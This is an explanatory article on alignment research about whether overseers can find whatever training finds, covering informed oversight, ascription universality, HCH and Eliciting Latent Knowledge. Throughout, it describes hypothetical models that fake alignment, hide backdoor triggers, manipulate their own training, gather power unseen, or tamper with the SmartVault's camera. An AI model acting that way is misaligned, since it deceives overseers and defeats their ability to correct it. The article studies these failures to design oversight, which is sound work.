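# Arguments that oversight can find whatever the training optimizer can find

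## What does it mean for an overseer to match the training optimizer?

In AI safety research, the matching claim is that an overseer can find, expose or explain anything a training process can find, using resources comparable to those the training process used. Several proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors depend on some version of this claim. It is sometimes called "learnability parity", which can be confusing because a parity function is something else in learning theory.

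The claim addresses the worry that a model chosen for its measured behaviour may contain things nobody measured, such as a fact it does not report or a flaw that appears only on unusual inputs. Since training put those things there, the hope is that an overseer with a similar search method and a similar budget can find them.

### Training as search

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training starts from more or less random values. A program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats with another batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning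 Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes such algorithms as searches through a space of possible parameters and calls the searching process the "base optimizer", which means the same thing as "training optimizer".

Ordinarily, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training data get the same loss, however different they are inside. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to run mazes in which every door happens to be red. The designers' reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On those mazes, a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would be the same, so training cannot favour an agent that goes for doors over one that goes for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the furniture.

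That agent is only mistaken about the objective. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own objective, has learned enough about the training objective to score well on it, and does so to further its own. Such a model behaves well in training because it models the training process, and it may behave badly elsewhere. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

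More training on behaviour may not make an AI system aligned. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that a system with ambitious long-term goals would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reinforce those goals along with the good behaviour, and perhaps only make the system smarter.

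### The overseer and the budget

The overseer is whatever judges the model: a person, a person with AI assistance, or another trained model. With unlimited time, it could run the model on every possible input and check the results. But there are about 10^470 possible 100-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so the question is only interesting for an overseer with limited time.

The natural budget for oversight is the cost of training. If a model costs $100 million to train and overseeing it costs a thousand times as much, no developer will pay the $100 billion, and one that did would lose to a rival that skipped oversight. Researchers call a method competitive if it adds only a modest multiple to the cost of the model without it. A comment on the forum post *three kinds of competitiveness* also separates how hard it is to train a system to succeed at its objective from how useful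 the system is once it succeeds. Oversight that costs little but works only on weak models fails on usefulness.

### The claim as a schema

Stated generally, the matching claim runs as follows:

> For every training process T that uses resources C to produce a model, there is an oversight process E that uses resources comparable to C and produces something sufficient to tell the model's good behaviour from its bad behaviour.

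This is more a template than a single claim, because each proposal defines most of its terms differently. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the closest thing to a standard version. It conjectures that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour is no harder than finding the model and running it. (ARC uses "explanation" in a formal sense, and the explanation may be as large as the model and unreadable to people.) Christiano's older *Towards formalizing universality* sets a related requirement, that a question-answering system be better informed than any particular simpler computation. This version compares the overseer with the computation it judges, and leaves out how hard that computation is to find.

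The strength of the schema depends largely on the words "every" and "comparable". "Every" makes it a worst-case claim, which a single contrived training process would refute. A developer might be content with a claim about the training processes that people actually run. "Comparable" can mean a small multiple of C or, as theorists often allow, any polynomial in C. The difference is enormous in practice, because C squared is a polynomial, and for a training run of 10^25 operations it is 10^50.

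What E produces also varies, and the maze agent can serve to show the options. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the agent is going for doors or for red things. E might deliver any of these:

- a true answer to the question "are you heading for the door?", taken from whatever the agent's network has computed about its surroundings;
- a critique, in which a second system points out that a particular route makes sense only if redness is the target;
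- a trigger, here a maze with a blue door and a red chair, on which the agent goes wrong;
- a readout of an internal variable, such as a direction in the network's activations that tracks redness;
- an explanation of why the agent reaches doors in training, specific enough to show that the success runs through colour.

Some of these are more demanding than others. A trigger answers the question for one maze but may reveal little about the mechanism. A good enough explanation would predict the triggers. The readout is useful only if the agent's choices depend on the variable, which has to be established separately.

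### Existence, finding, checking and cost

The claim "if gradient descent can find it, so can we" covers four questions: whether the object the overseer wants exists, whether the overseer can find it, whether the overseer can check that it is the right one, and what resources each step requires.

People who work on the problem give these questions very different odds. Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. The other is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it in the first place, which he gives odds of "less than 50-50". In its earlier post, ARC divided the work into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations, and checking whether an explanation accounts for a particular instance of a behaviour. It expected to make progress on defining and checking explanations,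 and considered finding them the main technical risk.

Finding an answer can take much more work than checking it. For example, 10,403 is the product of 101 and 103. Someone who has only the number 10,403 can look for its factors by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will succeed on the twenty-sixth attempt, with 101. Checking a proposed factor takes one division.

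The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as numbers grow. In September 2026 Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit challenge number with the help of the AI model Claude and published the two 135-digit factors (*RSA-896*, Weis 2026). Anyone with a computer can multiply them and confirm the result in an instant. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026), finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years). Weis used a better method than trial division, which could require testing more than 10^132 primes for a number that size.

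The numbers that protect real communications are larger still, usually 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. No fast method for factoring them on a non-quantum computer is publicly known. Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper attacks on old 1,024-bit keys in November 2026, but 2,048-bit keys remained secure, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. The word "publicly" matters because in December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery that affects encryption algorithms now in use but declined to say which algorithms, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

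No one has proved that factoring is hard. Even P ≠ NP, the more general conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly, is still unproved. In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that complexity theorists had long regarded as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Arguments about oversight that depend on factoring being hard therefore rest on an assumption, though much of the world's computer security also depends on it.

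Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of some 617-digit number. The overseer can check any candidate trigger by running the model on it, but finding one that works means factoring the number. The model only has to store the number and multiply, so it can recognise the trigger with little computation and without containing any method for producing it.

Easy checking still helps a great deal, because the overseer can score candidates and search for one that scores well. As ARC points out, given a formal definition of an explanation and a procedure that verifies one, the overseer can use gradient descent to find an explanation, just as the developer used it to train the model. This does not work when the overseer cannot check the answer. For example, if a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, and the overseer cannot tell a real person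 from a doctored camera feed, the overseer has no score for training the model to answer honestly.

### Function classes and PAC learning

Theorists can't prove anything about what a training process can find without specifying the set of functions it can select from, which is called a function class. One example is the set of all decision trees with at most ten questions. Another is the set of all functions that a network of a given design can compute as its weights vary.

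In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of success at learning a class of functions. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner that sees enough random examples can, with high probability, reach any desired accuracy, whichever function in the class produced the labels. It is efficiently PAC learnable if the learner also runs in polynomial time.

Suppose a vaccine spoils above some unknown temperature t. The function class contains the rule "spoiled if warmer than t" for each possible t. The learner sees a random sample of past shipments, each with its highest temperature and a label, spoiled or fine, and adopts as its threshold the lowest temperature at which it has seen spoilage. It can err only on shipments that fall between the true t and its threshold. For its error rate to exceed 5%, every example in the sample must have missed the band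 of temperatures just above t that holds 5% of all shipments. The chance that 90 examples all miss it is 0.95^90, or just under 1%. So 90 examples give the learner at least a 99% chance of being right about at least 95% of shipments.

The guarantee is limited in a way that matters for oversight, because it covers only new inputs from the same source as the sample and allows a small error rate on them. A model that goes wrong on one input in a billion satisfies even a 99.999% guarantee.

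In these terms, "whatever training can find" means any function in a class that a learner can learn efficiently, and the claim that oversight can match training becomes a question about what else follows from efficient learning. One version of the question is whether it is also possible to train and explain a model together. Another version is a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a function from the class and a defender has to notice when an input triggers it.

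### What the overseer can see

The answer to all four questions depends on what the overseer has in front of it.

An overseer that sees only outputs can choose inputs, run the model and read the results, but this method is poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, an overseer that tests a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while a service that handles a billion requests a day would have one a day on average. Hilton adds that a change in circumstances can make such failures much more common, as it would for the model waiting for 2032. There are also questions this overseer can't answer even in principle. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether a system internally searches for ways to meet an objective as a fact about its structure, and two systems with identical outputs can differ in whether they search this way.

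An overseer that sees the weights can run all of the same tests, and can also record every intermediate value, alter parts of the network and observe the effect. It can see the whole computation, as someone with a program's full source code can, but this doesn't guarantee that it understands what it sees. Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, which solves maths problems drawn from a simple distribution at a high rate. Nobody can work out that rate by analysing how the network operates, so the only way to learn it is to run the model and count the correct answers.

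An overseer that also sees the training history has the data, the sequence of updates and the intermediate versions of the model. This can make a trigger far easier to find. For example, a malicious developer could have made the earlier model, whose trigger is a pair of prime factors, by picking two primes, multiplying them and storing the product. An overseer with only the finished weights would have to factor a 617-digit number to find the trigger, while one with a full record of the process could copy the primes from it.

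Gradient descent leaves no such record, but ARC's argument uses the training history in a similar way. It starts with a simple local search, which tries small random changes to a model and keeps those that lower the loss. If the overseer already has a good explanation of the model at step N, it only needs to revise that explanation for step N+1, and ARC hopes the revision is no bigger than the change to the model. One huge search would then become many small ones, each about as hard as the corresponding training step. ARC concedes that gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, but thinks an argument that worked for local search would very plausibly extend to it. The argument also doesn't directly help an auditor who receives a finished model with no record of its training.

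## Why was a more capable overseer thought to be enough, and what went wrong?

The earliest form of the matching claim compared the overseer's abilities with the agent's but did not consider search budgets. In Paul Christiano's writing from about 2016, the overseer was meant to be more capable than the agent it trained, so it was expected to be able to judge anything the agent did.

Christiano was studying agents that learn from approval. The agent proposes an action, an overseer rates it, and training adjusts the agent to earn higher ratings. The approach needs a very capable overseer, and *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, proposes a way to get one. With plenty of time to think, a weak agent can supervise a slightly smarter one, which can then supervise the next. In a later version, called iterated amplification, a team does the long thinking.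 A person splits a question into parts, hands them to many copies of the current agent, and combines the answers. The team trains the next agent, and copies of that agent join the next team.

### The informed oversight argument

The argument that this is safe has three premises:

1. The overseer, as a person with many copies of the previous agent, is more capable than the agent in training.
2. A more capable reasoner can judge whatever a less capable one does.
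3. Training works, so the agent chooses the action for which it expects the highest rating.

The agent therefore does what is best by the overseer's standards, and it has no information that would let it earn a high rating for a bad action.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states what the second premise requires. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y to the overseer, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives for it. Oversight is adequate if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict which way the overseer's errors will go. Then E[B(y)] = E[U(y)] for every action y the agent could take, where the expectations are the agent's own. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward therefore also picks the one with the highest expected value to the overseer.

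The argument requires the overseer to judge every action better than the agent could. An overseer can be more capable overall and still have gaps, and an agent that maximises reward will tend to choose actions that fall in those gaps. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible actions, and the overseer judges 999 of them better than the agent could. The last one is harmful, but the overseer rates it highest, and the agent knows why that rating is wrong. The agent will still take the harmful action. Informed oversight is the problem of closing such gaps by giving the overseer enough information about how the agent reached its decision.

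### What a less capable agent can know

Christiano's standard example is plagiarism. An overseer wants an original story and rewards the agent for originality. The agent needs only one book to copy from, but an overseer who has only the text would have to compare it with every book the agent might have used. Even an overseer who is a much better writer and critic than the agent may not have read that book. The overseer can check what the agent looked up in an external memory, but has no such record if training stored the book in the agent's weights.

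The overseer's task is harder than the agent's because of the order in which they work, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. The agent can search until it finds an action for which it knows a relevant argument that the overseer won't think of. The overseer sees only the action and has to work out which of countless possible arguments matters.

The agent may also have learned facts from its training data that the overseer can't recall at will. The overseer can have the same data, but its explicit reasoning isn't guaranteed to extract everything that gradient descent did. Christiano illustrates the problem with a computer security example, in which a computer's owner rewards an AI system whenever there seems to have been no attack. The system can earn that reward by stopping attackers or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. Even an overseer who watches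 every bit that crosses the network may be unable to tell which the system did.

The overseer could give a low rating to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano objects that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that can't take them won't be competitive. He also doubts that the rule is clear, since any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it doesn't. The overseer also can't just accept whatever has worked before, because the agent may know that a result only looked good.

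The overseer could also make the agent explain itself, but an agent optimizing for a high rating has no reason to mention the argument against its own action. The debate approach trains a second agent to supply that argument. Christiano thinks such hints may not be enough when an agent's knowledge consists of complicated regularities in its training data.

An overseer that needs a lot of resources is less of a problem if it judges actions only rarely. If judging an action takes ten times the resources of producing one, the overseer has to judge fewer than one action in ten for oversight to use less than running the agent does.

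### Ascription universality

To fix this, Christiano replaced the requirement that the overseer be "more capable than the agent" with the requirement that it "knows everything the agent knows". *Towards formalizing universality* turns this into a definition, called ascription universality. The definition has to specify what a computation "knows" and when one set of beliefs is better than another.

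It is easy to find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The agent might lie, or might not be a program that answers questions, so the definition allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves which positions it believes are good. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, it "knows" that 113,327 is prime. The main restriction is that the method of ascribing beliefs can't solve the hard part of the problem itself, so a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

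It would be too much to require the overseer to be more accurate than the agent on every question, since even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the point of view of someone deciding whom to trust, such as the developers. Write E for the developers' expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer epistemically dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

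> E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The left side is the developers' best estimate of X once they learn Φ. The right side is what they then expect the overseer's estimate to be. Suppose they learn that the overseer puts the chance of plagiarism at 10%, while the agent's computation implies 90%. The overseer dominates only if the developers' own estimate is then 10%, unaffected by the agent's 90%.

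A system is ascription universal if it dominates every computation C in this way, given a budget that depends on the size of C. Christiano wants a system with budget kn to dominate whatever the same kind of system could compute with budget n, where k is a constant greater than 1. In the idealised version, the overseer searches perfectly and needs to know only how complex C is. In the practical version, the overseer uses C as a hint, for instance by sharing weights and activations with the agent's network throughout training.

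This would restore the second premise. If the agent's computation reflects that a story came from a certain book, the overseer knows it too and can lower the rating. More generally, if the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the overseer expects a₁ to be more valuable. The developers defer to the overseer even after hearing what the agent believes, so they must also expect a₁ to be better.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the developers' judgement, because it describes what they should expect, not what will happen. An agent could still beat the overseer by luck, with an assumption that looked silly but turned out to be true. Similarly, if one program prints "P = NP" and another prints "P ≠ NP", one of them is right, but neither gives anyone a reason to believe its answer.

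Luck becomes a serious problem when something selects for it, because a process that tries a huge number of computations may find one that tricks the overseer, even if that computation has no beliefs about how the trick works. Christiano therefore requires the overseer to dominate the entire process, including the selection. For a neural network, the selection is the training run, so the overseer has to dominate gradient descent as well as the model it produces.

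Christiano thinks oversight is easiest when the model reasons in familiar ways. For example, training might find a program that makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the training data can check how well the rules explain that data, conclude that they are probably true, and make the same deductions.

A stranger program might fill in a large table of numbers subject to certain constraints and use one entry as its forecast. Past forecasts can show that this entry is reliable. The other entries may also encode accurate beliefs about the world, but the overseer can't read them without a translation. Christiano hopes that finding the translation isn't much harder than finding the program. He concedes that finding an argument for why the program works could be much harder, so he wants an overseer that can learn to trust the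 table without such an argument.

### The Ramanujan objection

Christiano's main candidate for a universal overseer was HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Every conclusion must be reached through steps that a person can take and put into words.

Alex Zhu objected to this in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, often with little explanation of how he reached them. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify such results, but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that generated them. If it can't, HCH would not dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did.

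One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem.

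A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that such stories make Ramanujan's thinking sound more mysterious than it was. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which is usually solved with continued fractions. The continued fraction for the square root of 2 gives the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and, later, 577/408. Setting 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range. An experienced mathematician could plausibly spot the connection within a minute. The reply also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

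This makes Ramanujan less of an exception, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. According to the reply, his speed came from hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, but training gives a neural network the same kind of rapid recognition, built up over many examples. The steps may all exist and still take a lot of work to recover. As late as 2011 and 2012, researchers found that passing comments in Ramanujan's writings were deep results that nobody had suspected.

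Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano closely about these proposals, found it plausible that HCH could learn why the theorem prover works and reason the same way. But he saw no reason for the computation this required to stay within a constant multiple of the prover's own. It might grow faster than any polynomial, since understanding the prover could require new theory, such as an account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Another commenter suggested a weaker rule, under which HCH would reject any computation it couldn't understand within its compute budget. That would be safer, but HCH might reject the prover early on.

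Christiano answered that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition "because it works". If Ramanujan's formulas keep passing checks, the overseer has reason to trust the next one. The overseer has to do more only when the intuition also reflects facts that can't be tested against the same record. He added that knowing what a model knows is a narrower task than understanding everything it does. Linear regression, for example, probably knows nothing its user doesn't, although it finds a good formula much more easily than a person could by hand.

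Dai pointed out that the prover's past success doesn't show whether it is right in general or only where someone can check. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record on the checked formulas, so that record isn't evidence for one over the other. Developers who start out thinking the first is nine times as likely should hold the same odds after a thousand verified formulas. Christiano replied that being right only where someone checks is probably not catastrophic unless the prover is also working towards some end of its own, such as earning trust in order to exploit it later. An overseer that dominated the prover would know about that aim. So HCH may not need to reproduce an honest intuition, but it does need some way to tell an honest one from a strategic one, and it can't do that from the formulas alone.

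### Relying on the model's own knowledge

Christiano extended the idea to stranger failures in *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* (2021). He assumes that, throughout training, developers have a question-answering system that reflects everything the model knows. The overseer can then use any unusual ability the model acquires, so a simple method can produce sophisticated oversight when it is needed.

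His first example is gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Suppose the model can tell that a small change to its parameters, which would bring them to a setting θ, would put it on a path towards much better-aligned parameters. It arranges to behave badly at θ, so that θ gets a high loss and training moves away from it. This requires the model to understand its parameters and how the loss depends on them. The question-answering system has the same understanding, so developers can ask it what the loss at θ should be. The system assigns θ a low loss, and training continues towards the better parameters.

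The other example is a plan that takes generations. Christiano compares people to a population without microscopes, who see cancer as random misfortune, and the AI system to someone with a model of the microscopic world. Such a system could gather power unseen while behaving impeccably for years. But it could only make that plan if its knowledge extended to the distant future, and a question-answering system that generalised equally well could tell people what was coming.

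In the discussion of *Mundane solutions to exotic problems*, one reader asked what "epistemic competitiveness", the property the essay relies on, meant. The answer offered was ascription universality, which Christiano had presented as a preliminary definition. Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just penalise gradient hacking. Christiano was less sure that his assumption would be enough for that. He was "reasonably comfortable" only with the claim that if a model could use its knowledge to make training worse, an overseer could use that knowledge to improve training, though he still worried about "how shaky the abstractions are". He also acknowledged that a method for extracting what a model knows about the world might fail on what it knows about itself, but he doubted it.

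Both examples assume that the question-answering system already exists. Building one may be difficult if gradient descent can learn about the world faster than people can do the science needed to check the system's answers.

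## Can people or trained reporters learn what gradient descent has learned?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried to work out how developers could train a question-answering system that reflects what a model knows. Latent knowledge is whatever a model has learned and uses but doesn't report. While working on how to extract it, a problem usually shortened to ELK, they considered several versions of the matching claim. Some versions require people to learn what gradient descent has learned, while others rely on a trained component to do this for them.

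### The SmartVault

Their running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many mechanisms for stopping thieves, which an AI system operates because they are too complicated for a person. The system's main part is the predictor, a neural network that takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through possible sequences, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

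Some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. People who see only the video would approve. But the predictor probably couldn't have predicted that video correctly unless its computation somehow reflected the tampering. Developers would like to be able to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get the correct answer, which is no.

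So they attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases nobody can judge.

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

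- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

In the easy cases a person would believe the truth, so the two reporters agree. When a convincing fake replaces the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Their training losses are identical, so the loss doesn't steer gradient descent toward either one. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since they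 think developers have promising ways to reduce labeling errors and the choice between the two reporters would remain even if there were no errors.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Their method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The builder then has to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or propose another way to train the reporter.

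The world the breaker describes only has to be possible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano explains that most techniques depend on what neural networks happen to learn, and that he wants one that works whatever they learn. A method that suits today's models could fail soon after models surpass people, leaving little time to replace it. The breaker must still find a clear-cut failure, in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better.

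Any solution must also be competitive with training the predictor alone.

Most of the counterexamples assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show direct influence and each variable's probabilities depend on the values of the variables that influence it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier. But they say a method should not fail if a predictor happens to reason with a Bayes net, and they see no reason why a messier predictor would be easier to question.

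### Can science keep pace with gradient descent?

One way to rule out the human simulator is to train on cases that would fool an ordinary observer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. A human operator plans an attack around flaw 9. An observer thinks to check only for flaws 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that nothing happened. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong.

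A reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 flaws will answer correctly in this case. But it is still a human simulator, so it will miss any attack that depends on something people don't know. For instance, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting an undiscovered property of transistors.

People would therefore have to learn more, and the next proposal is to have AI assistants automate science so that human understanding grows as fast as the predictor's. "Science" here covers all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, including reading, arguing and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods such as debate and iterated amplification make the assistants honest. The proposal still depends on a matching claim with people as the overseer, namely that people with AI help can learn whatever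 gradient descent can learn about the world, using similar resources.

The counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent adjusts parameters in whatever way improves the predictions, while people change their minds when an argument or experiment persuades them. These processes aren't linked, so there is no particular reason why learning the same thing should take the same amount of work in both.

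AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shape a protein will fold into, illustrates this. Training a system that can also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take far more resources than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. In a future where this was true of biology generally, the best route to biological knowledge would be to train large networks, and people might understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

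Even the best-informed human overseer that the predictor's budget could produce would then not know some of what the predictor had learned. A reporter that simulated this overseer would answer every training question correctly. It would go wrong only when the vault's AI exploited something the overseer didn't know, which is when the answer matters most.

This is an intuition about the resources required, and no measurement supports it. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is plausible. They allow that a builder could refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they didn't see how to show that. A method that has to work in the worst case would fail if gradient descent were far ahead in even one important subject.

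### Adopting the model that gradient descent finds

Imitative generalization is based on the idea that if gradient descent learns faster than people do, people could use it to choose their beliefs. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents the method as a way to give overseers access to everything a model has learned.

Let z be a proposed change to a person's picture of the world, which could be a very long document. Developers train a model to imitate the predictions that a person, with AI assistants, would make after accepting z. They then search for the z that makes those predictions most accurate, with a penalty for changes that the person finds improbable. In symbols, the search maximises

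> log p(z) + Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where p(z) is the probability that the person gives to z, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that the person, having accepted z, would give to what really happened in case i.

At best, this search finds the most accurate picture of the world that the predictor's budget allows, whether or not scientists could have reached it. A person who adopted that picture might know about the obscure property of transistors and could label attacks that exploit it.

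However, the person must also still know what a diamond is. The search selects for accurate predictions of the video, and the z that predicts best may not use "diamond" or "robber" at all. It might also keep the words but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. A person who adopted such a z could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

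The standard example pairs a person who thinks about solid objects with a model that represents atoms. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the real problem will look like this, and suspect that such a case would be relatively easy to handle. They worry more about a model whose workings don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They note that researchers can recognise some of the internal structure of large language models, but not much of the rest.

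### Learning a reporter for a finished model

Even when a model's ontology doesn't match ours, understanding the model may take much less work than discovering it, because people already have the model to study. Christiano and colleagues leave this possibility open. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the program, a computer to run it on, and software that turns its states into video. Finding the program's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program in hand, people could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to chairs and people, which might take only a few years.

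They hope that the right correspondence would be obvious once someone found it. If so, people could score candidate reporters by how well they fit, and train one to score well. But nobody has described how people would recognise the right correspondence for an arbitrary model. A search for a reporter whose answers look right to people could return the human simulator.

The matching claim now takes a narrower form: once the predictor exists, an honest reporter is easy to learn. To make training favour one, developers can add a penalty and minimise

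> loss on the answers + λ × penalty

where λ sets the penalty's weight. Both reporters have the same loss on the answers, so training should settle on whichever has the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity could favour the honest direct translator over the human simulator, but perhaps only when the predictor is small. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. The direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, but that dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows. Suppose the human simulator takes a million parameters, and the direct translator takes 100,000 for a small predictor and ten million for a large one. The penalty then favours the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one.

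Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. Their predictor simulates every cell. The imaginary people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they recognize certain objects by their size and movement. To say whether an object is present, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much storage. The rules for how the object behaves need not grow that fast, so once the objects contain enough cells, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator.

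The world has finite complexity, so translation can't keep getting harder in this way forever. But the penalty could fail long before that limit, and existing networks already look so complicated that a short dictionary seems doubtful.

Developers could penalise computation time instead. The human simulator must work through a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables and an answer depends on a large share of them, looking it up could take longer than simulating the person. If the person's reasoning takes a fixed amount of time, the penalty would favour the human simulator once the predictor is large enough.

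This is the weakest of the counterexamples because it depends on that "if". Many inferences about the world are extremely hard, and a human simulator that tries to make them as well as possible might need more and more time. The direct translator could reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and this advantage might grow as the predictor does. To exploit it, developers would need training questions that are hard for the human simulator and easy for the direct translator. Questions that require breaking a code don't help, since neither could break a good one. Christiano and colleagues had no suitable set of questions but couldn't rule one out, and they found this approach more hopeful than anything they had tried before.

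They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, while the direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if no one can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early will therefore say that it is safe.

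### Growing the reporter with the predictor

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* (2022) records that ARC received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. In one winning proposal, developers would train a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each a little more powerful than the one before, with a reporter for each, to avoid facing a large, alien predictor all at once. They would penalise the difference between each reporter and the next, and ignore the total complexity of the final reporter.

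For a simple enough M₁, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions, so the first reporter would be honest. Adjusting an honest reporter to suit the next predictor should then take a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates. ARC's later argument about revising an explanation at each step of training has the same structure.

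The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting. Suppose M_k simulates the Game of Life by tracking moving objects, and M_{k+1} starts to mix in a simulation of the individual cells:

> prediction = (1 − w) × object-based prediction + w × cell-based prediction

When w is close to zero, the predictor's output hardly changes, but an honest reporter still needs a complete second dictionary for whatever the cells represent. That dictionary is just as long when w is 0.01 as when it is 0.5, so a small training step can require a large step from the overseer. If a human simulator is shorter than the dictionary, the penalty favours adding the human simulator. That reporter would be honest about knowledge stored in the old form but would tell people what they expect to hear about the rest.

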